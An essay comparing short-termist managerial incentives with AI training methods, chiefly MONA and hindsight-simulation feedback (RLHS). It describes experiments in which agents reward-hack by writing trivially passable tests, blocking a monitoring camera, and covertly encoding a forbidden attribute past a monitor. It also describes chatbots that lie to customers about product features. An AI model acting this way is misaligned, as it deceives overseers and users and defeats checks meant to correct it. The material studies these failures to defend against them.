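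In Thakor's *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value* (2020), managers prefer long projects, the reverse of the usual preference, because long projects let them extract more from the firm for themselves. Some firms are therefore worth more when they insist on short projects. If Thakor is right about a particular firm, it may lose nothing by passing over a long project.

### When investors can see the spending

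In Stein's model, managers invest too little because investors cannot see how much the managers invest. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, get the same result when spending is hidden. Managers invest too much, however, if investors can see the spending but cannot judge how productive it is.

The reason is that high spending suggests good projects. Imagine two companies, one with strong projects and one with weak ones, that can each spend 60, 100 or 140. After subtracting the cost, they gain these amounts:

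| Spending | Gain with strong projects | Gain with weak projects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 10 |
| 140 | 50 | −20 |

The strong company should spend 100 and the weak one 60. Suppose each manager cares equally about today's share price and the eventual gain. If investors took spending of 100 as proof of strong projects, they would price the shares for a gain of 60. The weak company's manager would then copy that spending, because the average of the 60 in the share price and the actual gain of 10 is 35, while honest spending brings only 20. If the strong company spends 140, copying it would bring an average of 50 and −20, or 15, so the weak company's manager would not do it. The strong company therefore overspends, at 140, to set itself apart, which lowers its gain by 10. Investors again identify both companies correctly.

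The form of pay can also reverse the distortion. In *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, Narayanan (1996) finds that managers paid only in cash invest too little in the long term and managers paid only in stock invest too much, while a mixture of cash and restricted stock can produce the right amount. This is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that pay in shares makes managers shortsighted.

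### When the price itself is wrong

Even if managers hide nothing, they may cater to investors' mistakes. *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2023) describes a market like the one in Hellwig's 2026 paper, where buyers can see how much a company has invested but the price overreacts to news. Averaged over all possible news, such a price gives too much weight to extreme outcomes.

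This can lead to too much or too little investment, depending on whether the rare outcome is good or bad. A company with a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth 110 is worth 20 on average. If its shares are priced as though the chance of success were 15%, they will sell for 25 on average, and owners who plan to sell will invest too much. If the company instead has a 90% chance of being worth 110 and a 10% chance of being worth 10, it is worth 100 on average. Overweighting the rare outcome in the same way lowers the average price to 95, so owners who plan to sell will invest too little. In the model of Albagli and colleagues, the distortion in investment disappears if the owners keep all their shares.

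Disagreement among investors can also push a price too high. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, report evidence for a 2006 model by Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong. If half of investors think a share is worth 120 and half think it is worth 80, but the pessimists cannot bet against it, the optimists set the price, which then does not reflect the pessimists' opinion. The existing shareholders can profit by writing the manager a contract that rewards short-term performance and then selling to the optimists. Giving these shareholders more control over the manager would not stop the inflation, because they want it.

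### When a cut in investment is good news

Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, consider a company whose share price has just fallen. Investors cannot tell whether it has suffered lasting damage or will soon recover. The manager knows but cannot prove it. The manager can report higher earnings by cutting investment, which a healthy company can afford to do more easily than a damaged one.

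In their model, a company that invests *k* earns √(2βk) − k from it, where β is higher the less the shock has harmed the company. A healthy company with a β of 8 should invest 4, for a net gain of 4. A damaged one with a β of 2 should invest 1, for a net gain of 1. If both cut their investment by 1, the healthy company loses about 0.07 and the damaged one loses its entire gain. The healthy company therefore has more reason to cut, so high earnings after a shock are a sign of health even though investors know that managers cut investment to produce them. *Information, Investment Horizon, and Price Reactions* (1993) had earlier reached a similar result with a model in which better firms choose less valuable projects that pay off early, while worse firms choose more valuable, slower ones.

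The manager still invests too little, but investors benefit from a price that comes to reflect what the manager knows. Stein's model lacks this benefit because the manager has no private knowledge of the company's prospects, and investors just subtract the inflation. Stein therefore considers signal jamming somewhat worse, since a more informative price may at least help direct capital to where it is useful.

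An outsider who sees a company cut research and beat its earnings target cannot tell from that alone which of the two has happened. According to Aghamolla and colleagues, both kinds of model can explain why managers cut more when investors are less certain about the company and less when its earnings are noisier. But only their own model predicts that the companies least harmed by a shock have the most reason to cut, and that a company has less reason to cut if its earnings are already high before the investment decision, because its results are convincing without a cut. They report support for both predictions from companies whose shares came under selling pressure after a 2003 mutual fund scandal.

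## The view that predictions are safer than outcomes

Stein's manager inflates the share price by skipping an overhaul, which raises the profit that investors see. If an engineer who knew why machines need overhauls instead rated the decision on the day the manager made it, the rating would be low, and the extra profit would come too late to change it. On this view, the danger comes from rewarding results, and a forecast is safer if it comes from someone who judges the action itself.

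The engineer has to know about the decision, and Stein's investors lack that knowledge. Overseers of AI systems can often get it by recording what an agent does, but they may not understand what they see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody had to understand the move to know that it worked. When a score only approximates what people want, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

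### Approval in place of results

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves would be more likely to win.

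The agent acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits what it can do. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes in the design to do less harm. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly too, and people will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. Christiano hoped to raise the limit gradually by giving more capable agents more capable overseers.

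Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to a high return. MONA counts only the next reward and the overseer's approval of the action, Aₜ:

Rₜ₊₁ + Aₜ

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's later prospects. Similarly, a plant manager would receive a bonus based on this year's profit, adjusted up or down by an engineer's estimate of how each decision will affect later profits. Realized outcomes count for only one step, and the forecast replaces them after that.

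A learned critic can also make a forecast after one step, but it learns from the rewards that followed similar actions in the past. If an agent has earned high rewards by disabling a sensor, the critic will learn to forecast high rewards for disabling it. Under MONA, the overseer therefore may not base approval on what the agent's actions led to. The overseer may still commission research, ask another AI to assess the action, or have the agent explain why the action is a good idea.

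In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two ways for an agent to acquire foresight. It can come from the reward, because whoever sets the reward has thought about the future, or from optimization, because training credits early actions with later rewards. Their method removes the second source, but the agent can still learn long plans as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

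### What the agent has an incentive to control

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that return. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

Farquhar and colleagues analyze the incentives with a diagram whose arrows run from each action, state and reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. Their Theorem 3.1 applies this test to an agent about to take an action.

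In ordinary training, every later reward counts. An action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and so on, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. For example, it gains by using an early step to weaken a later evaluation. Under MONA, only the reward and approval for the current step count. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect anything the agent is trying to increase, so it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval.

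The agent still has an incentive to control approval, so it gains by making an action look better than it is. The theorem also does not cover accidents. If the first step of a hack happens to look good to the overseer, the agent may take it for that reason and then end up in a position it can exploit.

### Writing easy tests

In the clearest experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on short Python problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. A fixed model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

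One of the problems asks for a program that determines whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles would be valid and correct, but a program that always answers "True" would pass all of them.

Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct tests that all had the same answer, then write programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training, but its programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers trained ten agents with each method.

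Both methods used the same rewards, so MONA's advantage did not come from better supervision. Ordinary training credited the test-writing step with both its own rating and the reward the program earned later. This encouraged agents to write easy tests, which raise the later reward. MONA credited the step only with its own rating. The MONA agents did try easy tests during training, so they had the chance to learn the hack.

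The setting was artificial in that the researchers told Gemini to behave like a bad programmer. It was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve. The researchers suspect the instruction subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

### Blocking the camera

In a second experiment, the agent moves around a small grid and pushes boxes into a hole monitored by a camera. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. If the intended solution takes 5 steps and this one takes 15, their total rewards are 0.95 and 1.85.

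The researchers computed approval by working out how much reward a policy that behaves as intended would go on to collect from each position. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera.

They also added random errors to the approval. The one-step agent then did the task less reliably, but a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without any hacking. A longer horizon can make up for poor approval because the agent learns more from the real rewards. But if the horizon is too long, the agent can learn the hack, so the designer has to find a length that makes up for the poor approval without allowing the hack.

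A longer horizon does not always mean a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Changing the horizon therefore gives only rough control over how much an agent can achieve or exploit.

### When a trial run supplies the forecast

In another experiment, the agent had to assess loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The agent first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, while a second model checked for any mention of it. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time.

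Ordinary training produced an agent that made almost perfect decisions and rarely set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the original applications, its performance fell sharply, which showed that it was still using nationality. The MONA agent got about 70% of decisions right, and the same change did not affect its performance. The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained agent still left them out. They think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

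Next, the researchers kept MONA's one-step horizon but changed how they computed approval. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen model, meaning one that had stopped learning, and let it decide whether to make the loan. They used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen model, and the decisions depended on nationality again, even though the approval now came from a trial run instead of the overseer's guess.

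In the trial run, the agent's action affects the frozen model's decision, which sets the approval. The theorem had ruled out this path. The agent then gains from anything that improves the score, whether or not the overseer would have understood why. Freezing the second model keeps the agent from coordinating with a future version of itself, but the agent can still learn what the frozen model responds to.

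In a further check on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, and only later a better hack that depended on coordination. Some of the hacking was therefore close to the single-step kind, which they do not claim MONA prevents.

Another of their theorems shows that an accurate forecast can do the same damage as a trial run. If approval equals the later reward that the best possible policy would collect, training with MONA produces the policy with the highest total reward. The theorem is meant to show that MONA need not perform worse than ordinary training, but in the camera task, the policy with the highest total reward is the one that blocks the camera. MONA avoided the hack there because approval reflected what a well-behaved policy would earn. Jensen's argument that an accurate estimate is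 safe assumes an estimate of what the owners want, whereas an accurate forecast of a flawed score reproduces its flaws.

### From pure forecast to realized outcome

Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe. Approval from sources lower on the list depends more on what actually happens.

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the action would help | Rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out |
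| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rules out plans whose merits the overseer cannot see |
| The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and not reveal it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
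| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows every hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out. The main experiments used this kind of approval. The trial that used a frozen model as the overseer belongs in the fourth row. Farquhar and colleagues cite its failure as a reason for caution about hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see real or simulated consequences before they judge.

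The order is based mostly on an argument about incentives. The experiments compare only a few points on the list, and Farquhar and colleagues leave others to find the best balance for realistic tasks.

### Approval from a learned model

In practice, people could not rate every action of a busy agent, so a learned model would probably have to. Heath (2026) tried this in the camera gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it was part of the hack, and the action's approval score was the first minus the second.

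| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm the team's reported results but do not repeat its training. Only the third row is a new result, from a small experiment. Heath trained agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most setups once. The best learned-approval setup used 1,536 steps.

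An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it, and blocking the camera takes more skill than pushing in one box. Heath acknowledges that the absence of hacks may be due to too little training, or to a signal too weak for the agent to learn from. With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behavior or the hack.

The classifiers also learned from examples of both behaviors, so someone had to know what the hack looked like, but MONA is meant for cases in which nobody does. The exact approval in the second row has a similar advantage because it comes from a policy that already solves the task properly. The 99.9% result shows that an agent will follow good approval, but not whether an overseer who doesn't know the solution could provide it.

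### Flattery within a single step

MONA does not help if one action is enough to fool the overseer. A chatbot, for example, needs only a single answer to tell users what they want to hear. The test-writing agent could also cheat in one action, by writing a program that checked for each test input and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw this happen, although a penalty for long programs made it a poor strategy.

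They reply that single actions are easier to judge and usually do less harm. An agent has fewer ways to mislead an evaluator in one action than in a long series, and less opportunity to reach a situation no person has seen. The designer also chooses how much counts as a step, and should make it small enough to evaluate accurately. For a highly capable agent, the step might have to be very small.

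A reader of the blog post asked whether an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, a co-author, thought this unlikely for a fairly weak agent. If the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the overseer will see the wrong page at the next step and approve going back. The agent wastes some clicks but still books the table. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click before judging it, since that seems safe and prevents careless mistakes. His argument covers errors that show up quickly, but is less reassuring about actions whose damage appears years later, such as skipping an overhaul.

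### Good strategies that the overseer would reject

An overseer who thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a blunder would have given it low approval, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it. By design, the method gives up plans that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see.

The agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it can improve on the expert's own choice. It may also work faster than any person, or explain a new idea well enough to win approval. But asking for explanations gives the agent another way to fool the overseer in one step, by being persuasive.

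Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much one trusts the score. In Go, winning is all that matters, so there is little reason to give up a surprising move. But for an agent trained to make money online, a surprising plan could be a crime that nobody thought to penalize. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They judged that the AI systems of 2025 did not yet pose enough danger to justify the loss, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

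### Agents that look for the evaluator's errors

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to building agents that care about evaluations at all. Turner imagines a mother who can make her child care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. A child who cares about her evaluation has a reason to look for behavior that fools her, and a cleverer child will find more of it. An agent that wants high ratings will likewise search for actions that its overseer overrates, so the agent itself does the selecting in this form of selected error.

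The follow-up essay *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues that an agent's own values do not have to withstand such a search. Values guide the agent's thinking and are not a score for it to maximize. An agent that values learning will try to avoid being tricked about what counts as learning, because being tricked would make it learn less.

The objection applies most directly to Christiano's original proposal, in which the agent explicitly looks for the action with the highest expected rating. Turner does not object to using ratings in training, since an agent trained on them may end up caring about something else. MONA uses approval only in training, so the objection applies to it only if the trained agent comes to want approval. Turner also expects less trouble when an overseer rates actions instead of whole plans. With ten options at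 each of ten steps, an agent could search ten billion plans for the overseer's mistakes, but only ten actions at any one step. However, if a single action is several paragraphs of text, a clever agent still has plenty of room to find such mistakes.

Shah replied that Turner's alternative can go wrong in much the same way. The mother might instill a slightly wrong value, so that her child comes to value difficult work for its own sake, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Turner thinks that small errors in an agent's values matter less, because the agent is not searching for them. Shah thinks a capable agent with the wrong values will pursue the wrong thing just as hard. The MONA experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because they measured agents' behavior, not their values.

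Another problem for MONA is that an agent might have goals its rewards never encouraged, and might take a single step now that commits its later selves to those goals. Farquhar and colleagues consider this concern reasonable and attribute it largely to Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training. They do not think this is bound to happen, but a theorem about incentives cannot rule it out, because an agent's motives can differ from its incentives.

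### Prediction markets as overseers

The blog post lists prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, among the acceptable sources of approval. A market could draw on more knowledge than any single overseer. One reader objected that traders might correctly guess that an agent's steps will lead to a good score without understanding how, so approval would reward the same incomprehensible plans as training on outcomes does. Someone pointed out in reply that the paper covers this problem, and agreed that individual people could no longer claim to understand the agent's strategy.

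In the paper's loan example, traders who spotted that a rewritten application still conveyed nationality would predict a high score for the agent and bid the price up. They would have no reason to mention that the designers had forbidden conveying nationality. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the action, unknowingly rewarding a hack. This happens more reliably as the traders get better at forecasting the score.

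Much therefore depends on what the traders bet on. If they bet on the agent's score, their price includes the expected gain from any hack they foresee. Similarly, stock traders profit by predicting what a company's shares will be worth, so the share price can reward a manager for making money in a way that the shareholders would have forbidden if they had known about it.

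## The view that agents should be judged after the results are in

An overseer who rates an action in advance has to judge it by how it looks at the time, which the agent can often influence. A car dealer, for example, can describe a worn-out car so well that the buyer is happy with it until the gearbox fails. An overseer who has seen an action's results has less to predict, so the agent has less opportunity to distort the prediction.

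Companies can judge managers after the results are in by paying them years after a decision, or by keeping the right to take pay back. Developers can do the same with AI systems by giving feedback in hindsight, based on real or simulated consequences.

### Pay that waits

The manager who skipped maintenance came out 20 a share ahead by leaving after year 4, but would have lost 20 by waiting until the machines failed in year 5. A company can make managers wait through vesting, which sets when they may first sell shares or exercise options granted earlier.

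In *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity*, Laffont and Tirole (1987) model a manager who invests in the first period but may lose the job to a rival team before the investment pays off in the second. A manager with a 90% chance of staying invests roughly the right amount, but one with a 10% chance invests too little because the gain will probably go to the rival team.

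Stock options could solve this if departing managers kept them. But many contracts make managers exercise their options within 90 days of leaving, well before the investment pays off, and many takeovers leave no outstanding shares to hold. The manager then collects only the current price, which cannot reflect an investment the market does not know about. In a footnote, Laffont and Tirole mention forcing the outgoing team to buy and hold shares in its successor.

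They also explain why such an arrangement might not last. Once managers have left, their shares can no longer influence their decisions and only expose them to risk. A cautious manager would sell the shares for a little less than they are worth on average, so the manager and the new owners both gain by lifting the restriction. A manager who expects this has little reason to plan beyond their departure.

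In the model, when the investment costs money, the manager's options should increase over time. Weak incentives at first give the manager less reason to cut the investment for the sake of early profit, and stronger ones later let the manager share in the proceeds. When the investment consists of learning on the job, the stronger incentives can come first, because the same effort raises profit both now and later. The model also implies that shareholders can gain from takeover defenses, which Jensen distrusted, if a successor could make full use of what the manager had built.

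### How long to wait

Waiting to pay a manager reveals more about what the manager did, but it also makes the pay worth less to the manager. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) derives the best time to pay from this trade-off. It measures the benefit of waiting by changes in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the results so far are if the manager behaved well than if the manager did not.

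Suppose neglecting the machines saves a manager effort worth $10,000. Well-maintained machines never break down, while neglected ones have a one-in-five chance each year of a first breakdown. The manager loses the bonus if a machine breaks down before the payment date, and values money 10% less for each year it is delayed. To make neglect unattractive, the bonus must be at least $10,000 divided by both the chance of losing it and the fraction of its value left after the delay.

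| Bonus paid after | Chance that neglect has caused a breakdown | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | $55,600 |
| 3 years | 49% | $28,100 |
| 5 years | 67% | $25,200 |
| 10 years | 89% | $32,100 |

Five years without a breakdown are about three times as likely under a careful manager as under a neglectful one. After that, each year still adds some evidence, but too little to make up for the manager's impatience. If the company doesn't mind when it pays, it does best to wait five years. Delay would cost the company more if the manager needed the money for living expenses.

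With a clawback, the company pays the bonus early and can recover it later. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) evaluates proposals to make deferral and clawbacks compulsory in finance. In its model, an agent has one task with immediately visible results, such as bringing in business, and another, diligence, whose results emerge only gradually. A bank that pays its loan officers for every loan they sign rewards them for bringing in business and learns how diligent they were when borrowers stop paying.

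An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives reasons to doubt that compulsory schemes are worthwhile. Managers whose pay remains at stake for years may avoid risks that would be good for the company. Rules that make companies ignore short-term results also deprive them of useful information about how well managers are doing.

Hili, Laussel and Long (2016) argue in *Disentangling Managerial Incentives from a Dynamic Perspective* that whether to use the early information depends on how accurate it is. In their model, a manager's investment affects only the second year's profit, but the share price reflects an early signal of it. The company should let the manager sell all the shares at once, avoiding the risk of holding them, if that signal is less noisy than the signal of the manager's day-to-day effort, and should forbid the sale if it is noisier.

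However, the manager in this model can improve the signal only by investing more. Stein's manager can improve it by skipping an overhaul, and a precise signal strengthens the temptation to do so. Letting managers sell early is therefore safe only where the early signal is hard to fake.

### Foresight and hindsight

A chatbot that advises shoppers has an incentive like the car dealer's. If customers rate it at the end of the conversation, their ratings depend on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", proposes showing evaluators a simulation of what happens next before asking for a rating.

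There are two ways to estimate how useful a conversation was. Let U(s) be the benefit the customer can expect if the true state of the world is *s*, given what the customer will go on to do.

Foresight value = E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from a simulator's beliefs about the world

Suppose the chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer believes it and buys the set. Foresight value is high because the customer imagines watching an 8K picture, while hindsight value is low because it is based on a simulation of what happens when someone who wanted 8K takes this set home. The lie affects what the customer buys in both cases, but it makes the purchase look better only when value is judged by foresight.

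For this to work, the simulator must form its beliefs independently of the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator can then make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to lie. Suppose it is wrong one time in five about whether a set has the right resolution. If the evaluator gives +1 for a satisfied customer and −1 for a disappointed one, lying to sell the wrong set earns −0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8), while honestly selling the right one earns +0.6. With immediate feedback, a convincing lie earns as much as the truth, and more if no set in the shop has what the customer wants.

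The argument works better for random mistakes than for systematic ones. If the simulator always overrated one brand, the chatbot could learn to recommend that brand. Hindsight would remove the reward for lying about the brand's resolution, but training would instead reward the chatbot for following the simulator's error.

Evaluators also cannot watch the consequences forever. Liang and colleagues prove that if they watch for N steps, their comparison of two ways of behaving is off by at most

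γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at any step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 if they watch no further steps, 3.1 after ten and about 0.1 after 43. It shrinks because discounting makes late consequences count for little. The proof gives less comfort to someone who cares about damage in ten years almost as much as damage today, and it does not cover errors in the simulation itself.

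### Training a shopping assistant

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. Each customer has one essential requirement and can buy one of three items or leave. The chatbot sees a table of each item's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask about them.

The researchers' measure of true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that lacks the required feature. For a suitable item, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer wanted an 8K television, and the table listed 8K sets at $1,860 and $1,438 and a third set at $1,010 with no stated resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the $1,010 set, saying it was the cheapest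 with 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, provided the training feedback instead of people. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service. The chatbots were smaller models from the same family, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each advisory task had 10,000 training comparisons. The judge usually had only partial hindsight, which meant limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement.

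The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. One training method fits a reward model to the judge's choices and then trains the chatbot to score well on it, while the other trains the chatbot directly on those choices.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
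| With a reward model | Hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Directly from choices | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly from choices | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A customer who bought nothing would have scored 0, so these chatbots did more harm than good. The researchers used the chatbot's own small model as the weaker simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but training with it kept most of the benefit, as we would expect from the argument about random mistakes.

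The researchers found the same pattern with restaurant and course recommendations. Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. In a test of recognizing false answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

Training with hindsight did not make the chatbot fully honest. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which the table listed for models at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so a judge with partial hindsight had little reason to object. Results show what followed the customer's choice, but seldom what a different choice would have brought. Likewise, if a manager quietly drops a good project, no later accounts will list the profit it would have earned.

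### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tried the chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with 20 people in each of ten shopping scenarios. Half talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read prewritten replies from the chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

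| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are too close to tell apart, given how much individual ratings varied. People could not tell from the conversation which chatbot was serving them badly. First ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation among those who used the other one.

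The differences in utility and regret are far too large to be due to chance, but participants spent no money of their own, and the exercise took about five minutes. They gained hindsight only by being told a fact about the product, so the study does not test how people judge a purchase after owning it for months.

A separate check compared the language model's judgements with people's. In each of ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the model chose the same shop as the majority. That is encouraging, but a judge with only a 75% chance of agreeing with the majority in each scenario would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

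The hindsight judges also differed from the immediate judges in two ways at once, since they gave their verdict later and knew something about the product that the immediate judges did not. A judge who had the product table could have caught the lie about 8K resolution before anyone bought a television. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better information, which an overseer could sometimes have without waiting.

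### Paying on a best guess and revising it

A compromise is to pay immediately based on the best available forecast and adjust the payment as results arrive. If a manager receives a $10,000 bonus this year and results five years later show that $4,000 would have been right, the manager returns $6,000. This is the same as paying for changes in an estimate, except that the manager cannot avoid the last change by leaving.

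The manager still gains by having the money early. If the manager counts each year's delay as a 10% loss, returning $6,000 in five years is equivalent to paying about $3,500 today, so the inflated forecast was worth about $2,500. To remove that gain, the company would have to demand about $10,200 back. It would also have to find the former manager and collect the money, so holding part of the bonus in reserve may work better than a clawback.

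An AI developer could likewise train on a best-guess reward without waiting for results, then revise the reward when a user complains or an audit finds a fault. But until the correction comes, training keeps reinforcing actions whose rewards were too high, and by then the agent may have changed so much that it no longer takes those actions. Late results are noisy too, since a machine may fail because of a flood instead of a skipped overhaul. The developer must also store each action, its reward and the version of the agent that took it, then match these records to results that arrive months later.

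Revision also gives the agent more time to affect its own reward. An agent whose rewards can be revised for a year could gain by influencing anything evaluators will see during that year, including the records they rely on.

### When the agent can change the results

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback mainly because of this kind of influence. They describe the proposal by Liang and colleagues as a remedy for flattery, which takes only one step. They are concerned with multi-step plans that corrupt the results themselves. Their loan agent, for example, learned to steer the frozen model whose decisions set its approval. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to judge actions in advance and address flattery in other ways, such as with tools that help people evaluate work they could not judge alone.

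The shopping experiment does not answer this objection, because the chatbot could influence what the customer bought but not what was in the box. For the same reason, the simulator could ignore the conversation. If an agent can edit files, move money or repair machines, a useful simulator has to take its actions into account. When one of those actions makes a bad result look good, the simulation may look good too.

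But Farquhar and colleagues have not shown that their alternative would protect the shoppers. The people in the study rated a helpful chatbot and a harmful one almost equally, so an overseer who judges in advance would need much better information or tools than those people had.

Neither group has proposed a decisive test, but their arguments suggest what evidence each would have to accept. A test of Farquhar and colleagues' objection would use a realistic task in which an agent could tamper with the evidence over several steps. If agents trained with hindsight tried tampering during training but did not learn to do it, and a separate audit confirmed their results, the objection would be much weaker. A test of Liang and colleagues' position would repeat the shopping experiment with judges who have the product table but give their verdict before the purchase. If that produced chatbots as useful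 as the hindsight-trained ones, there would be little reason to wait for results in such cases.

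## Do managers paid by the share price cut investment?

A chief executive who is about to sell shares should invest as much as one who will keep them for years if Jensen was right, but less if Stein was right, at least in projects that investors cannot easily see.

It is difficult to test whether pay tied to the share price reduces investment, because boards choose how to pay their executives. A board that expects few good projects over the next few years may see little harm in letting its chief executive sell shares early. The company then invests little, but the pay contract did not cause that. Comparing executives by how many shares they sell does not solve the problem, because an executive who privately learns that the business is in trouble has reason to both sell shares and cut investment.

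Several earlier studies counted all the shares and options an executive held. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, point out that this measures the wrong thing, because shares that an executive means to keep for years should encourage long-term thinking. They suggest that this problem may explain why three studies found that executives with more equity did more to manage reported earnings, while a fourth found no link between equity and accounting fraud.

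### Shares that vest on schedule

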